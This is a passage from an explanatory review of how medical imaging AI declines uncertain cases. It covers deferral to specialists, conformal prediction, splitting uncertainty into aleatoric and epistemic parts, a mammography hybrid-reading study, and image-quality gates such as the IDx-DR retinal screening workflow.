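Two systems can also have the same selective risk while declining quite different cases. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used simulated videos of paired vesicles, tiny fluid-filled sacs. The task was to tell whether the two vesicles were still joined by a thin neck that might be out of view. The simulator recorded which videos contained too little evidence to decide.

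Their system forecasts each next frame twice, once assuming the vesicles are joined and once assuming they are separate. If both forecasts are about equally good, the video doesn't show which is true. The researchers then trained a selector to assign the highest penalty, 1, to wrong answers and 0.62 to lucky guesses on videos with too little evidence. They trained a selector built on ordinary classifiers the same way.

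At 80% coverage the two selectors had nearly identical selective risk, so a risk-coverage curve would have shown almost no difference between them. But the share of declined videos that really had too little evidence was 28.3 percentage points higher for the system with competing forecasts.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants software to recognise inadequate inputs, but the training depended on the simulator's labels. A clinic would need experts to mark which images lacked the necessary information, and experts often disagree. The test on real vesicles had only 11 cases, and one of them was a separated pair.

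### Handing declined cases to a person

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining. When a person takes over the declined cases, the penalty depends on how well that person does. In the basic calculation, the model defers if the expert's chance of error, plus the penalty for asking, is lower than the model's chance of error. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists training methods for deferring to one expert or choosing among several.

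Suppose that a wrong grade counts as a loss of 1, asking a specialist adds a loss of 0.05, and the model is 70% sure of its grade. Letting the model answer then has an expected loss of 0.30. If the photograph is sharp and the specialist would be right 90% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the model should defer. If the photograph is smeared and the specialist would be right only 65% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. With only these two options, the model should grade the unreadable photograph itself, because the specialist can't read it either. A sensible system needs a third option, retaking the photograph, with its own loss and chance of success.

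Learning whom to ask also takes data that many clinics don't have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the training examples include the experts' answers and that conditions stay the same after training. Its analysis doesn't cover experts who improve, tire or leave.

A risk-coverage curve for the model alone can be badly misleading. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that, on such a curve, the model appears to do best by declining every case, because it then makes no errors. But the patients still need a diagnosis, and the doctors who provide it make errors too.

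In the made-up example, suppose that a specialist's error rates on the four groups would be 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%, from the model's most confident group to its least.

| Photographs sent to the specialist | Model's errors | Specialist's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 150 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 300 | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| 500 | 10 | 52 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The model's errors fall with each row of the table, but total errors are lowest when the specialist reads half the photographs. Beyond that point, the model refers cases that it grades better than the specialist does.

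Konuk and colleagues found the same pattern in ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with assessments by 66 doctors. Combining the model with doctors worked better than either alone, but referring too many cases to doctors made the results worse. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed cancers and false alarms, by about 4% while using 75% less of the doctors' time. Images from unfamiliar hospitals and machines needed more human involvement, and the best threshold varied, so one that works in one hospital may be wrong for another.

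A doctor may know something the model doesn't and still not change the decision in a particular case. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a second opinion is valuable only if it could change what happens next. If treatment starts when the probability of disease reaches 83%, an opinion that raises it from 30% to 60% improves the estimate, but the patient still goes untreated.

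One test used five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. When both kinds of error mattered equally, consulting the radiologist had some estimated value in all 25. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, it had no estimated value in 18 of them. In that second setting, the radiologist's opinion would not have changed the decision in an average of 97.4% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most strongly. Likewise, a better photograph is worth taking only if it could change the patient's care.

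### Ambiguity and novelty

Researchers usually sort abstentions into ambiguity rejection, for cases close to the boundary between answers, and novelty rejection, for cases far from the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, attribute ambiguity to overlapping classes or wrong labels in the training set, and novelty to rare cases or a change in conditions after training. Wrong labels are a fault in the training data, not in the patient's photograph or the specialist's judgment, so neither remedy fits well.

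Chow's rule is designed for ambiguous inputs and can miss novel ones, because a model may be very confident about an input unlike any it has seen. For example, a program might separate healthy from diseased eyes by drawing a line between two clusters of points. Its confidence grows with distance from the line, so it will confidently grade a strange photograph as healthy if the photograph lands far out on the "healthy" side.

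Ndaoud and colleagues add a category they call accuracy rejection. Their system declines any input it can't classify while meeting its accuracy target, whether the cause is ambiguity or novelty. This is a reasonable way to control errors, but it doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces both kinds of rejection from one procedure. It returns a set of plausible answers, and the user chooses the permitted error rate, which is how often the set may leave out the true answer. For each possible answer, the program measures how strange the new case would look if that answer were right, compared with earlier cases whose answers are known. The p-value is the share of cases that look at least as strange. The set includes every answer whose p-value is above the permitted error rate.

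With a permitted error rate of 5%, three photographs might come out like this:

| p-value for "healthy" | p-value for "diseased" | Set of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | Healthy | The program answers |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | Healthy, diseased | Ambiguity rejection |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Empty | Novelty rejection |

The second photograph would look ordinary as either a healthy or a diseased eye, while the third would look odd as either. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) calls the largest p-value "credibility" and recommends scepticism when it is low, because even the best answer then fits poorly. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats cases with empty sets as outliers and scores a method partly by how often it abstains on classes absent from training.

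But whether a case counts as ambiguous or novel can depend on the permitted error rate, even with the same model and the same input. For example, the two possible answers for a photograph might have p-values of 0.08 and 0.03. At a permitted rate of 1%, both answers stay in the set and the case is ambiguous. At 5%, only the first stays, and the program answers. At 10%, the set is empty and the case is novel.

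Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, use three simulated classes to show how the permitted error rate affects when a classifier returns an empty set, meaning no label at all. At 20% permitted error, part of the data got empty sets. At 10%, that region shrank and an ambiguous region, where inputs got more than one label, appeared. At 5%, the empty region was gone and the ambiguous one had grown. They conclude that empty sets can come from anomalies, but also from a high permitted error rate or from classes that are easy to tell apart. An empty set is therefore weak evidence that an input is unusual, unless the permitted error rate is low.

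The guarantee also covers only the overall error rate across all sets. Ndaoud and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the single answers that a user would act on. When there are two possible answers, a set with both is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining errors all fall on the single answers. Suppose the overall error rate is exactly 5%, and 40% of sets have both answers, 1% are empty and 59% have one. The error rate among single answers is then (5% − 1%) ÷ 59%, or about 6.8%. In addition, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it may fail when a clinic buys a new camera.

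### Is a bad input ambiguous or novel?

Bad inputs can produce either kind of rejection, and so can good ones.

| | Ambiguity rejection | Novelty rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | Ordinary blur, common in the training set, that hides the signs separating healthy from diseased eyes | A smear on the lens of a kind that the training set never included |
| Good input | A sharp photograph of a red dot that could be either of two lesions | A sharp photograph of a rare disease that was absent from training |

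The two photographs in the top row need retaking, and the two in the bottom row need a specialist. We can work out only a photograph's column from the kind of rejection, so we can't use it to decide whether to retake the photograph or send it to a specialist.

The column for the same photograph can also change with the training data. Blur tends to cause ambiguity when developers train a model on thousands of blurred pictures, because it is then familiar, but it is a novelty if they remove every blurred picture first.

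Models do not reject every bad input. Blur that hides a few small haemorrhages could make a diseased eye look like a typical healthy one, and the model may then grade it as healthy with high confidence. This is one reason to check image quality with a separate model.

### Mammograms that the software was unsure about

Breast screening offers a large practical test of abstention. In the Netherlands, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a strategy in which AI decides alone when it is confident and leaves the rest to two radiologists (*Radiology*, August 2025). The dataset contained 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to the publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The researchers set the thresholds on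 half the data and tested them on the other half.

*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight ways of measuring uncertainty in software that reads mammograms. The software finds suspicious regions, scores each one and combines the results into a probability of cancer for the examination. Some of the measures use the probability itself, and others use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how much its output varies. The measures also differ in whether they consider only the most suspicious region or all of them.

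Three of the eight measures let the software decide some cases alone without lowering the programme's performance. The best was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy measures unpredictability, and for a yes-or-no question it depends only on how close the probability is to 50%. Setting a limit on it therefore applies Chow's rule to that region.

| | Hybrid strategy | Two radiologists for every examination |
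|---|---|---|
| Examinations decided by AI alone | 38.1% | None |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 examinations | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The differences in recall and detection were not statistically significant. The software ranked cancers above healthy cases more accurately in the examinations it classed as certain. Its AUC, which measures this ranking (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.96 for those examinations and 0.87 for the rest. Only one cancer that the radiologists had found would have been missed because of a confident but wrong prediction.

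Abstention made a large difference because the software was not especially good on its own. At the same specificity, the software detected 61.6% of cancers and two radiologists detected 72.3%, according to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*. Used alone and set to match the radiologists' detection rate, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as they did. A simpler strategy of sending radiologists only the examinations with the highest cancer scores would have left them with 91.1% of the reading.

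The results come from past examinations at one screening unit, with machines from one manufacturer. The researchers didn't measure reading time, and the 38% of examinations that the software decided may have been quick to read anyway. In the confident group, the software detected 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists 88.9%. At the published rates, that group contained only about 80 cancers, too few to rule out a modest real difference.

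The strategy did not separate poor images from difficult ones. It sent every uncertain examination to two radiologists and included no option to have a technician repeat one. The reported comparisons between certain and uncertain examinations cover breast density, age, tumour size and cancer type, but not image quality. The uncertainty score covered only the stage that classifies suspicious regions, so it would not have risen if the earlier stage had failed to mark a tumour, because of blur or for any other reason.

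In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. This suggests that part of the difficulty was in the images or the cancers themselves, not just in a weak model. Dense breasts were also more common among the uncertain cases. Dense tissue can hide a tumour even in a technically perfect mammogram, so repeating the mammogram would often not help, and another radiologist might not see the tumour either. Some of those women may have needed a different kind of scan.

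## Can a model's uncertainty show why it declined?

The Dutch mammography software gave each examination one uncertainty score. Such a score is enough to decide whether to decline, but it can't show what to do next. Suppose a retinal program assigns its most likely grade a probability of 0.7 for each of two photographs, one blurred and one sharp with a borderline lesion. If a nurse retakes both, the probability for the blurred one may rise to 0.95, while the other will probably stay near 0.7 because the lesion will look the same. The nurse couldn't have told from the original probabilities which photograph to retake.

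*Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained to produce an uncertainty score with each prediction. When the network declined the most uncertain chest X-rays, less than 25% of the set, its AUC on the rest rose by 8% to 0.91. The score helps a network decide when to abstain. But the same score is meant to account for image artifacts, ultrasound frames that show too little anatomy to identify the organ, and findings that radiologists dispute, and a clinic would handle each of those differently.

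### What blur does to information

Let Y be the right answer, X a sharp photograph and X′ a blurred copy of it. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which seeing the photograph reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. Blurring works only on the photograph and has no other access to the answer, so

**I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X)**

In words, degrading an input cannot add information about the answer. This result is known as the data-processing inequality.

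For example, suppose that half of all red dots are microaneurysms and half are haemorrhages, and that a sharp photograph always shows which kind a dot is. The photograph then carries 1 bit of information about the answer. If blur makes one dot in ten look like the other kind, the photograph carries only 0.53 bits. If the patient moves so much that every dot looks like the same smudge, it carries no information about the answer. If the blur is too slight to change how any dot looks, the photograph still carries the full bit.

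The inequality limits what the best possible reader could learn, averaged over many photographs, but a model's confidence can still rise as the photographs get worse.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Many researchers try to find the cause by splitting the uncertainty into two parts. They train several networks on the same task, an arrangement called an ensemble, and compare the answers. For a yes-or-no question, a network that gives "yes" a probability p has an entropy of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the network is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average probability, and it splits exactly:

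**total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them**

For M members with average probability p̄, this is H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I, where I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. This term is zero when every member gives the same probability, because knowing which member was chosen would then not help us predict the answer.

With two members, the calculation looks like this:

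| Members' probabilities of disease | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |

The ensemble's average is 50% in both of the first two rows, so the average alone can't distinguish them. Both members are uncertain in the first row, whereas in the second they give opposite answers with certainty.

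Researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty. High aleatoric uncertainty doesn't always mean the photograph should be retaken, and high epistemic uncertainty doesn't always mean a specialist should be called.

If dots like the red one in the sharp photograph had mixed labels in the training set, every network in the ensemble may settle on 50%, and the disagreement will be zero. A specialist might still identify the dot from a detail that none of the networks learned to use. If a photograph has a kind of smear that none of the networks has seen, each may react differently, so the disagreement is high even though the photograph needs retaking.

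Researchers also disagree about which type of uncertainty bad images fall under. In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) lists imaging artifacts under aleatoric uncertainty. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call artifacts and shadows "clearly epistemic", but say that blur and low resolution could count as aleatoric.

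### What happens to the estimates when images get worse?

Experiments with damaged images give mixed results. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes adding increasing noise to pictures of healthy and blighted leaves. The researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 runs per picture. The estimate rose steadily with the noise, so a worsening input looked like a gap in the model's knowledge.

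A model's uncertainty can show that an input is unusual without showing whether the input is inadequate. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) reports a test on noisy images of handwritten digits, using models that had not trained on such noise. One method's epistemic score distinguished noisy digits from clean ones well, with an AUC of 0.934, but the method classified only 47.92% of the noisy digits correctly. Another method classified 90.30% correctly under the same noise, so most of the noisy digits must have contained enough information to identify them. The first method correctly detected a problem with its input, but a better classifier could have identified most of the digits without cleaner images.

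Some uncertainty scores don't rise just because the evidence is evenly balanced. Ghesu and colleagues used a network that outputs amounts of evidence for and against a disease, e₊ and e₋. The uncertainty is 2 ÷ (e₊ + e₋ + 2). It is 1 with no evidence and 0.02 with 49 units on each side, although the probability of disease is 50% in both cases. In principle, this separates a lack of evidence from plentiful but balanced evidence, which is close to what a nurse would need to know.

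*Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) tests a score of this type, called vacuity, on deliberately damaged satellite pictures.

| Picture | Accuracy | Average vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | 0.074 |
| Strong blur | 87.9% | 0.130 |
| Strong cloud | 44.6% | 0.043 |
| Strong noise | 45.3% | 0.044 |

Blur raised vacuity by about three quarters but barely affected accuracy, while cloud and noise halved accuracy and lowered vacuity. A system that declined pictures with high vacuity would therefore tend to reject the blurred ones, most of which it could classify correctly, and accept the cloudy ones, which it would often misclassify.

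### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

Even if neither estimate means "bad input", the two might still be useful together if they measured different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this with 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each of the twelve methods to which the entropy formula applied, they ranked the test images by the aleatoric estimate and again by the epistemic one. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the second estimate added very little to the first.

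Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few training examples of the kinds of picture that people find ambiguous, so an ambiguous picture is often unfamiliar too. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired the entropy of an ordinary classifier with a separate measure of how far an image's features lay from those of the training images. However, the distance measure was the only method that the team had trained to detect corrupted images. That training used the same strength of corruption as the test, and the method's advantage disappeared at the next strength up.

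For the benchmark, the researchers tested epistemic estimates by checking whether they were higher for artificially corrupted images than for normal ones, and aleatoric estimates by comparing them with how much people disagreed about an image's label. Perfect estimates would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty for a corrupted photograph and high aleatoric uncertainty for a disputed one, which is nearly the reverse of the tempting rule.

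More recent studies are somewhat more encouraging. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, 2026) compares 17 methods on data whose true uncertainty is known. The researchers took 13 real tables of measurements and simulated the answers, so they could calculate how much uncertainty came from noise and how much from having too few examples. These two true amounts had an average correlation of 0.42. When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of explanations that still fitted the data, most methods' estimates of the two had a correlation no more than 0.15 above the true one. The team concludes that, by this definition, the mixing is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested.

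But estimates can be fairly independent and still be wrong. Across the methods, their correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. One reason is that disagreement misses errors that all the members share. An epistemic score should catch model limitations, but if a model is too simple for the pattern, every version of it may make the same mistake with little disagreement.

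Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates could pick out red ones. The two best methods overall did this almost perfectly, with AUCs of about 0.98. When the team compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the same two methods fell to 0.53 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. A separate classifier trained to tell these wines apart scored 0.954, so the wines were distinguishable from the data. By analogy, a score that reliably flags a black photograph may miss a subtle artifact. The study only tested predicting numbers from tables, so it can't show how well these methods would work on images.

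Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained 19 combinations of methods to outline lung nodules on CT, throat tumours on MRI, and the optic disc and cup in retinal photographs. If separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty works, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting altered images, such as blurred or noisy scans or photographs from a different camera. The aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where experts draw different outlines. For most combinations and tasks, the expected estimate did better. Ensembles of five separately trained networks did best, perhaps because separate training runs produce more varied networks than switching off random parts of one.

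In every combination with an epistemic component, disagreement averaged less than a fifth of the average entropy, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part. Multiplying the disagreement by a constant before adding the two did not help.

Training a model to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately may work better than splitting one prediction afterwards. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes models in which one part learns to predict avoidable errors (epistemic uncertainty) and another learns to predict ambiguity in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty). On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar separation,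 in which the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors and the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity.

Training models to predict how much people disagree about a label is probably the most promising line of work on uncertainty scores, but it doesn't tell a clinic whether the image is inadequate or the case is hard. People disagree about borderline lesions and about blurred images, so a score trained to predict their disagreement will be high for both.

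In *CUPID* (2026), the aleatoric score was best at finding errors in glaucoma detection, and the epistemic score was best for skin lesions. *CUPID* takes this to mean that noisy data caused most of the uncertainty in glaucoma detection and that gaps in the model caused more of it for skin lesions. That may be right, but a score can find errors without identifying their cause. Taking clearer glaucoma images and checking whether the errors went away would give better evidence.

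### Reducible by what?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the problem lies in the two categories themselves, because machine learning has too many distinct ideas of uncertainty for two words to cover. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would have after unlimited training, or the average entropy of an ensemble's members. These are generally different, though they can coincide in special cases.

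According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the average entropy only estimates how much uncertainty would remain with unlimited data, and disagreement only estimates how much that data would remove. Both estimates can be badly wrong when the model has been trained on few examples. The researchers found large errors even in very simple models where they could do every calculation exactly. Earlier experiments they cite suggest that assuming more data would remove all the uncertainty would sometimes have been more accurate than trusting the disagreement figure. On this view, the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark are unsurprising, since a model with too little data to answer may also have too little to estimate how much more data would help.

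How much uncertainty new data can remove also depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example. Every training case comes from group A, where the labels are coin flips. The model must predict labels in group B, where the label depends on a hidden bit that has no effect in group A. Under the entropy formula, the model has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. A million more cases from group A would not reduce it, but a single case from group B would remove it. A high epistemic score therefore doesn't show whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

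Young also shows that an ensemble's disagreement can stop reflecting this uncertainty as training continues. In a noisier version of the example, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, but the measured disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because all eight had learned to give the same reasonable, hedged prediction. When a well-trained ensemble agrees on 50%, we can't conclude that the answer is unknowable.

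Retaking a blurred photograph is also a way of collecting different data, although neither paper is about blurred photographs. The entropy formula has no term for a retake because it treats the photograph as fixed.

### Where do a selective model's errors come from?

Rabanser and Papernot start from a model's errors instead of its uncertainty. They measure the gap in accuracy between a real system and a perfect selector at the same coverage. In the earlier made-up example, the model declined 150 of 1,000 photographs and made 60 errors in its 850 answers. A perfect selector would have made none, so the gap is 60 ÷ 850, or about 7.1 percentage points.

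They prove that the gap can be no larger than the sum of five terms, one for each of the sources of error named earlier:

**gap ≤ noise + capacity + ranking + sampling + training and shift**

| Term | What it measures | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make on the accepted cases | How much people disagreed about the images' labels |
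| Capacity | How far the model falls short of the best possible rule | The size and design of the network |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases | The confidence score, including recalibrated scores and ensembles |
| Sampling | Chance variation in a limited test set | Not tested separately in the main experiments |
| Training and shift | Imperfect training, and changes in the data since then | Increasing corruption of the images, and slides from another hospital |

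The experimental results matched the theory's predictions. Noisier labels and smaller networks both widened the gap. Among the confidence scores, ensembles narrowed it most because they ranked the cases better. The gap widened again as image corruption grew worse, and declining the least confident cases no longer left mainly easy ones.

The terms don't measure each source's exact contribution, because their sum is only an upper limit and they interact. A larger network, for instance, often improves both capacity and ranking.

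Bad inputs also have no separate term. Blur that was common in training adds to the noise term, because even the best rule will sometimes get those photographs wrong. Unfamiliar blur adds to the shift term. Rabanser and Papernot suggest collecting additional or repeated labels to reduce noise, which makes sense when the labels are unreliable but would not help a patient whose photograph is blurred.

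A stronger reader's errors can put an upper limit on the noise term. In the made-up example, the specialist would make 42 errors on the 850 photographs that the model answered. The best possible reader of those photographs would make no more than that, so at least 18 of the model's 60 errors come from the model, though the calculation doesn't show which ones.

### Changing the input or changing the reader

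Rabanser and Papernot could attribute errors to a cause because they changed one thing at a time. The same approach works for a single declined case. Staff can give the model a different input, or give the same input to a different reader.

| Method | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retake the input or add information | A better input lets this model answer | The new input may be no better, or the score may rise by chance |
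| Restore the input with software | The degraded input still contained the answer, if results after restoration are reliably right | The software may invent detail |
| Degrade good inputs on purpose | Whether the model declines in response to a known kind of damage | It tests the model in general and does not diagnose a particular case |
| Train a separate quality predictor | The input differs in quality from good ones | The difference may not matter for the question |
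| Ask a stronger reader | The original input was adequate, if the reader is reliably right | A reader who fails may simply not be good enough |

Retaking the input is the most direct form of the better-input test, and clinics already do it. In observations reported in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), radiologists dealt with motion blur in MRI by repeating the scan or using a scanning sequence that corrects for movement. But a retake can fail even when the input is at fault, as when a cataract clouds the second retinal photograph as much as the first.

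A successful retake can mislead too. Some cases fall below a threshold by chance, and those will tend to score higher the second time even if nothing has improved. To show that blur caused the low scores, a clinic would need to compare retakes of blurred photographs with retakes of sharp ones that the model had also declined.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), researchers studied text questions that left a model uncertain. They sorted the questions by whether the cause seemed to be an ambiguous question or a gap in the model's knowledge, and then clarified them. Uncertainty fell sharply where ambiguity was the suspected cause, but it also fell modestly where the model seemed to lack knowledge. A small improvement after adding information is therefore weak evidence that the original input was inadequate.

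Restoring a photograph with software is a different test from retaking it, because the software can't add information about the patient. If the model answers reliably after restoration, the original photograph contained enough information, and the software helped the model use it. But restoration software has learned what retinas usually look like, so it may fill a blurred patch with healthy tissue. The model will then confidently grade an image that includes details that didn't come from the patient's eye.

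When researchers degrade an image deliberately, they know exactly what they did to it. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* uses 40 conditions, made from eight kinds of damage at five strengths, with the strongest level chosen to be rare in clinics. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes a test of medical models that read both images and text. The test adds noise or blur in steps until the picture is completely black. At each step, the model answers once with permission to say "I don't know" and once without it. According to the paper, removing this option also changes the prompt's wording, so the comparison can't isolate why the answers differ.

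On this scale, only the black picture is certain to contain no information about the patient. At every earlier step, an expert has to judge whether the answer is still visible. Without those judgments, we can't tell whether a model that declines halfway has recognised an unreadable image or failed to answer from a readable one.

Degrading a declined photograph further would not reveal much about it either. If extra blur doesn't change the score, the photograph may already have lost everything useful, or the model may never have used the fine detail.

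A quality predictor avoids this problem by using only the image, but it can detect differences that are irrelevant to the task. Wong and colleagues trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images. Some learned the clinical task of identifying the body part shown, and others learned to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's body mass index. The team tested whether the networks' uncertainty could be used to detect images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from less advanced scanners in Africa.

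Networks that had learned to identify the scanner were clearly the best at detecting the change in image quality, presumably because they had learned to notice texture and noise. But they were worse at deciding when the clinical model should abstain. An image can look quite different from the training set and still plainly show a femur. Abstaining based on the clinical model's own uncertainty generally left a more accurate set of answers.

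A stronger reader, whether a person or another model, tests whether the input is fine and the model is at fault. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a system in which five other models check the same CT scan as the main model for bleeding in the skull. If most of them agree with the main model, doctors can place more trust in its result. In a test on more than 2,900 scans, the system missed an error by the main model in only 4% of cases.

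Low agreement was especially common when a scan had subtle or ambiguous findings, and the system then advises a closer look. That is reasonable for a faint bleed on a good scan but may not help if the patient moved, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Five similar models also aren't necessarily better readers than the first. If they trained on similar scans, they may all fail on the same rare condition, and someone could wrongly blame the scan.

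(It would be simpler to ask the model why it declined, but *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that language models often abstain when they should and then name the wrong cause.)

A clinic could combine the two most direct methods on a random sample of declined cases by retaking each photograph and also sending the original to a specialist. It would then record which remedy worked in each case. With enough of these records, developers could train a model to predict the remedy directly, instead of inferring it from average entropy or disagreement, which may not match it.

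## How do medical imaging systems check image quality?

If software declines only after trying to interpret an image, someone has to work out whether the image was the problem. A quality gate reduces that guesswork by rejecting an input as unfit, either before the main prediction or separately from it. In eye screening, the check can run while the patient is still at the camera, so the operator can act on the result immediately.

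### One eye examination, step by step

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise it, the agency's first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The software's maker funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. The camera operators were practice staff who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

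An examination went like this:

1. The operator took two photographs of each eye through the undilated pupil. One was centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot with the sharpest vision.
2. A quality program checked the four photographs within seconds. It has separate detectors for the area of retina in view, focus, colour balance and exposure. If the set failed, the program reported whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality.
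3. The operator could try again, up to three attempts in all.
4. If all three failed, the software recommended dilating the pupils. The operator gave eye drops, waited until both pupils were at least 5 mm wide or 30 minutes had passed, and then had three more attempts.
5. Once a set passed, a separate program looked for signs of disease, such as microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy.
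6. If no set passed, the software reported "insufficient quality" and gave no disease result. In a screening programme, this patient would go to an eye specialist, who can look at the retina directly.

The message in step 2 separates an incomplete input from a degraded one, so the operator knows whether to aim the camera differently.

An expert reading centre graded 852 of the participants from its own, more detailed images. The software gave a disease result for 819 of them, or 96.1%, which is its diagnosability (called "imageability" in the trial). The figure excludes 40 people without a completed grade from the centre, some of whom may also have been hard to photograph.

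The published percentages also allow a rough count of how many people succeeded on each attempt, assuming the 33 people without a result used all six.

| Attempt | Pupils | People still without a usable set | Succeeded on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undilated | 852 | 530 (62%) |
| 2 | Undilated | 322 | 70 (22%) |
| 3 | Undilated | 252 | 26 (10%) |
| 4 | Dilated | 226 | 161 (71%) |
| 5 | Dilated | 65 | 28 (43%) |
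| 6 | Dilated | 37 | 4 (11%) |

Repeating the photographs soon stopped helping. The drops then made usable photographs possible for most of the remaining people, even though three earlier attempts had failed. This comes close to isolating the effect of better input, because the patient and the software stayed the same and only the pupil changed. A small pupil was evidently the obstacle for most of these people.

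Eye drops can't clear a cataract, so at some point the sensible remedy for an eye with one is a different kind of examination. The researchers could not analyse 73 participants, who lacked either a software result or a reference grade. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could assess, compared with 10% of the other participants.

Ten of the 33 people without a result (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who got one. The numbers are too small to establish a real difference, but they do show that failing the quality check doesn't indicate a healthy eye.

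### Who decides what counts as good enough?

Most quality models learn from images that people have labelled. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues, 2022) describes TrueImage 2.0, which checks the photographs that patients send to dermatologists. Dermatology residents at Stanford graded 1,700 of these photographs from A to F, according to whether they could make a clinical decision from them. For each poor photograph, they also marked the reason, such as blur, bad lighting, or a lesion that was cropped or the wrong size in the frame. The researchers trained the software to predict the verdict and the reasons separately, and it gives a reason only when it rejects a photograph.

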